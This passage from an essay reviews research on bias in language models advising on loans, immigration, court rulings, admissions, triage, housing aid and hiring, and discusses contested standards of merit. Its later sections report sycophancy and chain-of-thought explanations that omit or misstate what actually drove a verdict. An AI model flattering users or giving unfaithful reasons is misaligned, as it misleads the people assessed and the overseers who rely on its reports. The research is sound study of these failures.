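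Mistral would pass an audit that looked only at its decisions, but its reasons for denial differed by area. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. When Mistral denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-area versions. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high can pay some off or dispute the figure, but "Other" doesn't tell her what to fix or dispute. The finance-trained Llama model cited credit history more often when the area had a large minority population, though no application contained any credit history.

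A real lender would probably see smaller gaps than Agarwal and colleagues found. Their prompt stated the minority percentage openly, which a lender has no good reason to do, and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. They also used a chat format that most of the models weren't trained on. Vohra and Ravikiran's name-swap test of newer models found no clear racial gap in credit advice, though those results were imprecise.

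Human lenders' decisions also differ by race, so they are not a neutral standard. In 2023 lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of White ones, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found racial disparities after accounting for credit score, income and debt. Lenders also gave "Other" as the reason for denial more often for applicants of colour. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly widened Qwen's.

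### Immigration

In a 2015 experiment, Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins asked Americans to imagine they were immigration officials and choose between two applicants. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 such choices and compared the models' choices with those of the human participants. Each applicant had nine randomly chosen characteristics, including gender, country, education, job and reason for coming.

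Mao and Zhao estimated a weight for each characteristic to measure how much it counted. If two applicants differ in only one characteristic, the difference between their weights gives the chance of choosing one over the other. The formula is the same one that converts a model's margin between "yes" and "no" into a probability at a temperature of 1. The table converts some of the weights into percentages.

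| Chance of choosing | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a job contract over someone who will look for work | 65 | 91 | 99 |
| A doctor over a janitor | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| A woman over a man | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| Someone fleeing persecution over someone joining family | 56 | 47 | 58 |
| Someone who used an interpreter over someone who spoke broken English | 38 | 58 | 48 |
| An Iraqi over an Indian | 35 | 48 | 59 |

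The models mostly favored the same traits in immigration applicants as people did, such as education, skilled work and a job offer, but much more strongly. People choosing between a janitor and an otherwise identical doctor picked the janitor about one time in three, while GPT-4 almost always picked the doctor. GPT-4 also rejected nearly all applicants who had once entered the country illegally, whereas people were only less likely to accept them.

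The models differed most clearly from people on nationality. People were biased against applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, while GPT-4's choices slightly favoured Iraqis and Sudanese. Yet when Mao and Zhao asked GPT-4 about these countries, it responded that applicants from all three might need extra security checks. An auditor who had only questioned the model would therefore have expected the opposite of what it chose. Mao and Zhao also write that both models preferred applicants who used an interpreter to those who spoke broken English, but the weights they report show this only for GPT-3.5.

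Both models are old, and officials usually assess each applicant against legal criteria instead of choosing between two applicants. Governments have so far tried language models for narrower tasks. Britain's Home Office, for example, tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the official who decides the case, and published an evaluation in 2025. The official can still read the full transcript, but an official who relies on the summary won't notice what it leaves out.

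### Judging and punishment

Some judges already consult language models. The Guardian reported in 2023 that Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Colombia, had used ChatGPT when deciding whether an autistic child's insurance should cover all the costs of his treatment.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who mocked the court. A non-binding precedent supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent 25 times.

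When the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the earlier ruling affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character had no detectable effect. The judges were influenced by the defendant's character and not detectably by the earlier ruling. The figures for the judges are rough because only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case. GPT-4o also had to work from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling because the originals were too long for it.

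The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case. A passenger is severely injured in a car crash and is owed $750,000 for pain and suffering. Kansas law would cap this at $250,000 and Nebraska law wouldn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. In half the versions, the court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test were correct 52% of the time.

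The judges' real error rate was probably lower than the measured rate of nearly half. They applied the cap in only 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the flexible standard than under the fixed rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought the cap unfair to a badly injured woman and used whatever discretion they had to avoid it. The flexible standard arguably allows this, in which case some of their "errors" were legitimate judgments.

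Neither experiment varied the defendant's race or asked for a sentence. Both posed legal questions that the materials largely settled, which left little room for sympathy or prejudice. Judges have much more discretion in sentencing, as the survey about a single burglary showed. A model that ignores a defendant's character when the law points one way might still be influenced by it when choosing between two years and four. GPT-5's perfect record also doesn't extend to every legal dispute. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models were asked which side should win in a series of invented disputes. Even at a temperature of zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions.

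### Education

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested how language models treat poorer applicants to American colleges. They invented 30,000 applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are in real admissions data. Four small open-weight models, in the role of admissions committee members at 60 colleges, answered "admit" or "reject" a total of 4.8 million times.

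Academic performance mattered most, but among applicants with similar records, the models favoured poorer ones. Applicants who qualified for a low-income waiver of the application fee had odds of admission 1.9 to 5.9 times as high as those who didn't, depending on the model. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. The models also favoured applicants whose parents hadn't been to college. Postcodes, a less direct sign of income, had only a slight effect, which favoured applicants from richer areas.

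A preference for poorer applicants is easier to defend than a preference for a name, because many colleges deliberately consider the obstacles an applicant has faced. But the college should decide how much those obstacles count. Given the exact acceptance rate of a highly selective college, Gemma admitted 27% of the poorest fifth of applicants with top academic records, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth with similar records. The models also differed greatly in how many applicants they admitted. Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants to colleges that accept fewer than 15%, while Llama rejected nearly everyone.

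Llama admitted a more realistic share of applicants when it had to give a short justification. Nghiem and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for reasons amplified the preference for poorer applicants, and in some cases the models cited hardship as a reason to admit a weak applicant. But in their statistical results, the effects of fee waivers and family education generally shrank when the models gave reasons.

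There is less evidence on grading. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same writing different scores depending on what it was told about the student's race, social class or school. That model is long out of date, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons of student selection in which even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model. A school would therefore have to test the version it uses. It would also have to test each subject separately, because a marker should ignore prose style in a maths answer but not in an essay.

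### Emergency care and pain

In the largest medical test, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to the hospital system's summary, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for patients with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. This ratio doesn't show how many patients would be affected, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%. When the researchers retested 500 cases on GPT-5, it did no better than GPT-4o, according to *New Model,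 Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025).

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found almost no evidence of either bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, presenting each case with every combination of four patient races and two sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise enough to rule out differences of a full point on a ten-point scale. Their estimates for strong painkillers were much less precise, and in one part of the research they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

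The choice of model mattered far more. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

These findings may be compatible, because the Mount Sinai researchers included income, homelessness and sexuality, which produced some of their most striking results. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that compared models' decisions with what later happened to the patients. Homelessness, drug use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance didn't.

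The direction of these effects varies. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all rated the urgency of identical symptoms differently depending on the patient's social position, in a way that protected poorer patients. A postcode alone reliably had this effect only on Gemini. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), mentioning stable housing changed 19% of one model's urgency ratings, nearly always downwards, and mentioning homelessness changed 18%, mostly upwards. Some of these differences may be medically justified. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover, but a low income does not justify skipping a scan.

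Some apparent bias is only random variation. Young and Matthews cite tests in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 10% and 44% of triage decisions. They also cite tests of other clinical systems in which between 2.5% and 24% of decisions changed even though the prompt stayed the same. Changes that consistently disadvantage one group are better evidence of bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which the same patient received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when described as a woman. The difference is small, but random variation would not produce a consistent advantage for men across so many cases.

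### Priority for housing aid

American cities have far fewer places in supported housing than people who need them, and many use a questionnaire to score how vulnerable each household is. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models rank real households from St. Louis. The models used answers that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people had given between 2021 and 2024. They compared households two at a time, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to protect the households' privacy, so they could not use the strongest commercial models.

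Each model ranked every group twice, and the correlation between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order both times. A family's place in the queue could therefore depend mainly on which run the city used. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the city's official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The prompt may partly explain this, because it mentioned need and limited resources but did not include an instruction to put the most vulnerable first.

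For single adults, the official questionnaire predicted who received intensive help somewhat better than the models did. For families and young people, neither predicted this much better than chance. Many things besides vulnerability affect who gets a place, including which places are vacant that day.

In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues asked eight models to choose between households in ten pairs, giving them only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Seven models gave the better housing to the lower-risk household, where it might do more lasting good. American policy, which the city is supposed to follow, gives priority to the most vulnerable households instead.

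A city could check a model's consistency before relying on its ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, look for circular judgments, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can respect all three. If *r* is the share of all groups of three that are circular, then for a large number of households the standard measure of consistency is approximately

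$$\zeta \approx 1 - 4r$$

A model that never contradicted itself would score 1, and one that made 5% of the groups circular would score about 0.8. Choosing at random from each pair would make a quarter of the groups circular and give a score of about 0.

A model could score high on coherence in every run but produce a different ranking each time, so Pokharel and colleagues recommend also measuring agreement between runs. On the homelessness and emergency data, Llama's rankings were the most coherent within a run, while Qwen's changed least between runs. Neither measure can detect a model that is consistently biased.

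### What can be checked later, and what a mistake costs

Better evidence about validity is possible in some of these fields than in others, because later events sometimes show whether a decision was right.

| Decision | What later events can show | What a wrong answer can cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Whether approved applicants repay | A home, or a debt they can't afford |
| Immigration | Seldom what happens to those refused | Separation from family, or return to danger |
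| Court ruling or sentence | Whether a higher court overturns it, and whether released people reoffend | Money or liberty |
| Grade | Nothing decisive, though a second marker may disagree | A qualification or a place on a course |
| College admission | Whether admitted students graduate | A place, though other colleges may offer one |
| Emergency triage | The diagnosis, often within days, for patients at every level of urgency | Lasting injury or death |
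| Housing aid | Whether the household becomes homeless again | Months in a shelter or on the street |

Triage offers the best chance to test advice against outcomes, because a hospital eventually learns what was wrong with most of the patients it kept waiting, while a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. But the triage decision also affects the outcome. A patient who does well after urgent treatment may never have been in danger, or the treatment may have saved her. Housing aid has the same problem, since a family that stays housed after receiving aid may have needed it or may have been able to manage without it.

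An outside checker mostly has to judge a grade or an asylum refusal by the process, for example by whether the same file gets the same answer, whether the advice follows the published criteria, and whether irrelevant details change it.

The harm an error does also depends on how soon someone can correct it. A teacher can mark an essay again, and a rejected borrower can apply to another bank, though she may lose the house in the meantime. An appeal may succeed only after an asylum seeker has been deported and can no longer be reached. In an emergency department, a correct diagnosis made within hours may still come too late to help the patient.

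## Advice where people disagree about the standard

When a hospital chooses a ward manager, two well-informed people can agree on every fact about the candidates and still disagree about who is better, because they have different ideas of what makes a good manager. A diagnosis is different because people can recognise whether it is right or wrong, even when it comes late.

### Why merit stays in dispute

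In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that when people disagree because they have different ideas of a concept, no argument can settle some of their disputes, although each side has respectable reasons and evidence. In his example, two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera mean the same thing by those words, so they can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, examining the paint won't settle the question, because they have different ideas of art.

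Gallie called the concepts behind these disagreements essentially contested and gave four main conditions. The concept must credit someone or something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to sensibly rank those parts differently by importance. New circumstances must also be able to change what counts, in ways nobody can predict. People who use the concept also know that others use it differently, and partly understand why. Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which one team specialises in speed and another in accuracy. Each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays the game best.

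He added two conditions to separate such disputes from confusion, in which people use one word for two different things. All sides must trace their idea back to the same admired example, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve what that example achieved.

Merit fits the four main conditions well. A good nurse has clinical skill, experience, a calming manner and the capacity to learn, and a ward that takes on new kinds of patient may start to value qualities it used to ignore. Good character fits too. A nurse who reported her last employer for unsafe staffing looks honest to one manager and disloyal to another. Need fits less neatly because it isn't an achievement, but people contest it in the same way. They argue, for example, over whether a family with a sick child should come before one that has been homeless for longer. Gallie discussed social justice, which some people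 understand as rewarding merit and others as providing the necessities of a decent life to everyone who does their share.

### Two nurses and two rankings

Suppose two nurses apply to manage a ward, and everyone agrees on their scores out of 100 for experience and potential. One manager gives experience 60% of the weight and potential 40%, while another reverses those weights.

| | Experience | Potential | Total at 60:40 | Total at 40:60 |
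|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
| Nurse B | 65 | 85 | 73 | 77 |

If *w* is the weight on experience, nurse A's lead is

$$S_A - S_B = 25w - 25(1 - w) = 50w - 25$$

Nurse A ranks higher if experience counts for more than half, and nurse B ranks higher if it counts for less. Neither manager has made a mistake about the nurses or the arithmetic.

How the hospital scores potential is also a choice. If it marked potential so generously that the nurses were 10 points apart instead of 25, nurse A would win at either weighting. A 40:60 weighting therefore means little until someone has decided how much potential a point represents.

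The weight given to each criterion affects which candidate wins only when each candidate is better than the other on at least one criterion. A nurse with both more experience and more potential wins under any weighting, as do the stronger candidates in the pairs that Castleman and colleagues built.

A model that answers "nurse A" has in effect given experience more than half the weight, even if it didn't calculate a weighted sum. A recruiter who reads a paragraph about nurse A's long service won't learn that nurse B would have been chosen under an equally reasonable standard. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this either, since a model that always ranks experience first could receive a strong reliance certificate.

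### Working out the weights from the verdicts

Researchers can infer how much weight a model gives each trait from a large number of its verdicts. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with profiles based on those of freelance software developers in France. They generated every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements and several other traits, which gave 10,800 profiles, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, the model rated the chance of hiring out of 10.

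Because every trait appears equally often with every other, a trait's weight is the difference between the average scores of profiles with it and without it. The table shows the largest effect of several traits, compared with a profile that matches the project well.

| Difference from a well-matched profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.19 |
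| Quite different technical skills | −0.69 |
| A daily rate that differs from the client's | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.50 |
| A bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

A simple sum of such weights explained 90% of the variation in the scores, so Gemini scored developers much as if it were adding up points on a scorecard, though no client had provided one. Too little experience lowered a developer's score more than three times as much as having the wrong skills. Gemini heavily penalised a preference for remote work but hardly penalised a preference for part-time work, and its explanations described working hours as negotiable. It also gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client had offered, on the grounds that a low rate might indicate limited experience. Some clients would agree, but a client who wanted good work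 at a low price would never learn that the low rate had reduced the developer's score.

Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference to the average score, but the weights varied slightly with the name. Missing experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, while having no reputation on the platform lowered them by 0.07 points more. These differences are tiny compared with the weight on experience, but they show that two groups can receive the same average score under slightly different standards, which a comparison of averages would miss.

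The model's weights depend on the task. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it relied more on skills and on social and demographic traits when it ranked profiles side by side. The size of each weight also depends on the range tested. The least experienced developers had one year of experience when the client wanted five, and falling one year short would presumably have mattered less. The study tested only one model, which is now old. No recruiters judged the same profiles, so the study can't show whether the model's weights differ from theirs.

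### The same assessment, a different decision

In Poland, local boards decide whether a disabled person qualifies for some kinds of support. They consider, among other things, whether the person needs constant or long-term help because of a greatly reduced ability to live independently. The regulations explain this as being unable to meet "basic life needs" without other people's help. If the board decides that the person does need such help, the family can receive substantial resources, for instance when a parent has to give up work to provide care.

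In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to assess invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. For each case, the respondent rated how well the person functioned, from 1 to 5, and then answered a yes-or-no question about support.

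The ratings had no statistically significant association with the support decisions among either the clinicians or the models, although one would expect lower ratings to go with more support. Wodziński and colleagues call this an inconsistency, which may be too strong. With 35 people and 21 model runs, the study could easily have missed a moderate association. The two questions also differ in scope, since a boy with severe dyslexia may function poorly at school but need no help to wash, dress or eat.

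Physicians and psychologists rated the people's functioning about equally, but physicians granted support in 3.7 of their ten cases on average and psychologists in 5.4. In interviews, most physicians described basic life needs as bodily functions and self-care, such as getting out of bed, preparing meals and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. The difference in support apparently came from the different standards the two groups applied.

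The models' advice was closer to the physicians' than to the psychologists'. The models granted support about as often as the physicians did, and most defined basic life needs as survival and self-care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition but didn't grant support more often, so a model may not always apply the standard it states. An autistic adult who can cook and dress but can't explain a problem to a landlord would be less likely to get support under the definition most models used than under the psychologists'. A board that used a model as an independent second opinion would mostly get the medical view again.

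The models expressed little confidence in their own judgment, averaging 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, compared with 29 for the clinicians. But higher scores weren't associated with more consistent decisions in either group, so a board can learn little from a model's modest tone about how carefully it has applied the standard.

### General opinions about work

Models also show leanings when researchers ask them about general claims. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of opposite statements on six workplace questions, such as "Remote Work is more productive than Office Work" and the same sentence with the two kinds of work swapped. The models could agree or disagree, strongly or not. The study repeated each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages and collected 43,200 answers. It scored them from −2 for strong disagreement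 to +2 for strong agreement and reversed the sign for the second statement in each pair, so a model that agreed equally with both would score zero.

All ten models leaned towards remote work, a four-day week and the view that people with gaps in their employment perform as well as others. Guey and colleagues know of no study that has established whether that view is true, and Bertrand and Mullainathan counted employment gaps as a weakness when they sorted their CVs. All ten also preferred hiring with AI assistance to hiring by people alone. An employer who asks a language model whether to use one for recruitment should keep that preference in mind, though the result doesn't explain it.

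The paper reports that all ten models favoured female managers, but nine of them rejected, on average, both the claim that men tend to be more effective managers and the claim that women do. Someone who thinks that men and women manage equally well would also reject both. The measured preference comes from how much more firmly these models rejected the claim that favours men. GPT-5.2, for example, strongly rejected that claim, with an average of −2.00. Guey and colleagues describe its answer to the opposite claim as partial support for women, but under their own scoring rule it was a milder rejection, at −0.98. The answers about older and younger workers follow the same pattern in nine of the ten models. On remote work, by contrast, GPT-5.2 showed a preference in the ordinary sense, agreeing with one claim and rejecting the other.

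Guey and colleagues call a leaning a bias only where an outside norm exists to measure it against. Equal-employment law provides one for gender and age, but there is no such norm for how long a working week should be. A model's agreement with a general statement also doesn't determine how it will treat a particular CV. It might agree that employment gaps don't matter and still mark down an applicant who has one.

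### Who made the model, and who is asking

The company that made a model can influence its judgments of people's character and conduct. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations. They simply asked each model to tell them about the person. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was on a five-point scale.

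Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were especially critical of people known for opposing China's government. American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese differed most. The American models were much warmer about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were much warmer about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that Google's Gemini leaned towards progressive values and xAI's Grok towards conservative nationalism. The same model could also assess a person differently in another language. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes this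 kind of geopolitical bias to post-training and adds that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

Famous people are a special case because the training data are full of opinions about them, but not about an unknown job applicant. Still, if an applicant's CV mentions work for a protest movement or a state-owned company, a model may well draw on the same attitudes when it judges the applicant's character, and an employer who switched to another supplier's model could get a different judgment.

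Advice can also depend on who asks for it, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases on average. An earlier test, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found a rate of 42%, with a range from 18% to 65% between models.

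Reddit voters can be wrong, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that depends less on the voters. They gave four recent models 1,000 quarrels, each told once by one party and once by the other, and counted how often a model cleared both tellers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82% of quarrels through the programming interface that developers use, but in 43% through the chat website. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both tellers more often on the website, by 24 percentage points. A model could clear both without contradicting itself, because it had only two answers to choose from and might have thought that neither person had done much wrong. The gap between the interface and the website still matters for audits, since researchers mostly test models through the programming interface and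 a manager using the website may get different advice.

People who receive such advice may find it hard to notice the problem. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were afterwards more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher. The version of the paper that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

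Inside an organisation, the person typing is usually a manager, landlord or caseworker rather than the person being assessed. If models treat a manager's account of a difficult employee as they treat one side of a family quarrel, they will tend to support the manager. The quarrels in these tests were personal, so this is a reasonable worry rather than a finding. Training a model to agree less isn't a complete answer, because someone has to decide how much agreement is right. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such attempt. It measures excessive criticism as well as sycophancy, and doesn't claim to have established what the best reply would be. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that when advice has no clear right answer, the same words can be proper support in one case and flattery in another.

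### Should a model give the verdict?

There are four main views on what a model should do when a hospital asks it to choose between the two nurses.

The model could refuse to give a verdict. No fact about the nurses settles how much experience should count, and a confident paragraph from a model makes that choice look like a finding. If the model declines, a person has to make the choice and can be asked to defend it. Refusal is technically possible, since one model in the workplace study, GLM-4.7 Flash, gave neutral answers 30% to 55% of the time, though the others rarely did. But the hospital will still appoint someone, and a recruiter who decides alone also applies unstated weights and may favour applicants with names like Emily. Refusing completely is also hard, because a recruiter who can't get a verdict can ask for a summary of each file, and the model then has to decide what to put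 first. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that even a model that presents several viewpoints makes subjective choices about what to emphasise. Refusal makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo and a qualified person will read the whole file anyway, as in an asylum case.

Others would have the model apply a standard that the institution supplies. The hospital has the authority to decide that experience counts for 60%. It can publish the rule, treat every applicant alike and answer complaints about it. It could also have the model score each quality separately and leave the weighting to a spreadsheet. Rubin and Grissom got good results with a detailed rubric, which supports this approach. However, written standards still leave room for interpretation. Polish regulations spell out what limited independence means, yet two professions read the same words differently. Giving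 potential a weight of 40% doesn't settle how many points a promising nurse deserves. Models don't always keep to the standard either. Roy and colleagues found that a model took off five times as many points for one required skill as for another. If the rule is unfair, a model that follows it perfectly will apply the unfairness to everyone, though applicants can at least challenge a rule that they can read.

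A third approach is for the model to explain how its answer depends on the standard. For the two nurses, it would recommend nurse A if experience counts for more than half and nurse B otherwise. That advice is accurate given the agreed scores, and it leaves the choice of values to the hospital. The approach becomes unwieldy with 400 applicants and a dozen criteria. It also lets a recruiter who already prefers nurse B choose weights that justify hiring her after seeing the applicants. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone opens a file. It can then ask the model to point out pairs of applicants whose order would reverse if the weights changed slightly. For ordinary hiring, this mixture of the second and third approaches seems the easiest to defend, because applicants and managers can see the contested choice and people can spend their time on the close cases.

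Finally, the model might give its own judgment, as human advisers do. Employers routinely ask referees and senior colleagues for opinions on contested matters without expecting them to show how they weighted each criterion. An experienced ward manager may recognise promise that no rubric describes, and some verdicts can be better than others even when people disagree about the standard. Gallie thought that respectable arguments could support a contested judgment even if they couldn't make everyone accept it. A model trained on a great deal of writing about nursing might offer arguments of that quality.

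But a hospital usually knows something about its human advisers. It can discount the colleague who always prefers long service and ask another who doesn't. A model's preferences are harder to discover, and they can change with the maker, the language and the person asking. Gallie's defence of contested concepts also depends on rivalry. The bowling teams improve because the supporters of speed and the supporters of accuracy keep trying to win each other over. Fifty recruiters with different ideas of merit supply some of that rivalry, and replacing them with a single model would end it, even if the model's idea of merit were good. A hospital could keep some variety by treating a model's opinion as one vote on a panel and asking models from several makers. But Bone and colleagues found that post-training makes models agree more about whom to reject, so the extra votes would add less variety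 than the hospital might expect.

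## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a hospital asks a language model which of two nurses should manage a ward, the reply usually includes reasons. If those reasons include nurse A's long experience, the hospital will probably tell nurse B that she wasn't chosen because she had less experience. That explanation may be false even if every fact in the reply is right, because something else in the files could have led the model to choose nurse A.

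### Four meanings of transparency

In Hayes, van de Poel and Steen's account, transparency is always transparency of something, for a particular audience and purpose. People who ask for transparent advice about others can want at least four different things.

| What is open to view | What nurse B might learn | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Experience counts for 60% and potential for 40% | Read the rule, ideally before anyone applies |
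| The evidence | Her CV shows two years in charge of a ward | Find the line in the CV |
| The real reasons | She lost because of those two years | Change the two years to eight and ask again |
| The way to challenge the decision | She can correct a wrong date and get a new decision | Submit a correction and see what happens |

A hospital choosing between two nurses can give its real reason, state a standard, cite accurate evidence or allow a challenge without doing all four. If it drew lots and told both nurses so, it would be giving the real reason with no standard or evidence behind it. If it used a model, it could publish the weight it gives each criterion and quote both CVs accurately while the model's choice depended on nurse B's name. Nurse B could also challenge a misread date without ever learning what determined the decision.

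### How written reasoning relates to the verdict

Language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A recruiter can ask for these steps, and developers now train reasoning models that produce them by default.

A model's reasoning can influence its verdict only if it comes first, because the model works from what it has already written. Even then, the CV is still in the prompt, and the model can draw on it directly when it picks "yes" or "no". The applicant's name can also affect which arguments the model writes. Those arguments would then contribute to the verdict without mentioning the name's effect on them.

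An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the verdict. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) says an explanation can fall short by stating reasons that weren't the true ones or by omitting reasons that mattered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that the answer has to depend on the written steps. They expect the text to cover the important causes, but not every calculation inside the model.

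Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for numbers close to those two. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and that method works, but the description left out the lookup table. A model could similarly explain rejecting a job applicant with the reasons a recruitment textbook would give, and leave out something that influenced the decision.

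The best-known early demonstration came from Miles Turpin and others in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, with examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong answer in detail. The researchers could see that something had misled the models because the questions had known answers. A decision about a nurse has no known correct answer, so a reader is much less likely to notice that the model has been misled.

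### Searching for the reasons a model leaves out

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem in decisions about people. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model rarely cites it in its reasoning. Most audits begin with a factor the researchers already suspect, such as race, but Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors to test.

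The researchers used 1,336 CVs paired with a software engineering job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Software sorted each set into ten groups of similar files. A language model read three files from each group and proposed factors that might sway a biased reader. It didn't see any decisions, so it couldn't fit its guesses to them. Another model then wrote two versions of each file, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed or reversed it. To test gender, for example, it might change "Christopher" to "Christina" and "he" to "she". A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors, mostly to avoid rewrites that also changed something else.

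Seven models released in 2025 judged both versions and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether decisions flipped in one direction more often than chance would explain. They began with small samples, dropped unpromising factors early and set a stricter standard of evidence to account for the number of factors tested.

The last step was to check the reasoning. Suppose the decision flipped in *N* pairs, and the model cited the factor as a reason in *C* of them. The factor counted as unverbalized if

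$$\frac{C}{N} \leq 0.3$$

A response counts as citing an applicant's gender only if its reasoning uses gender as a reason, so just repeating that she is called Christina doesn't count. Another language model judged whether each response met this standard, and it agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples.

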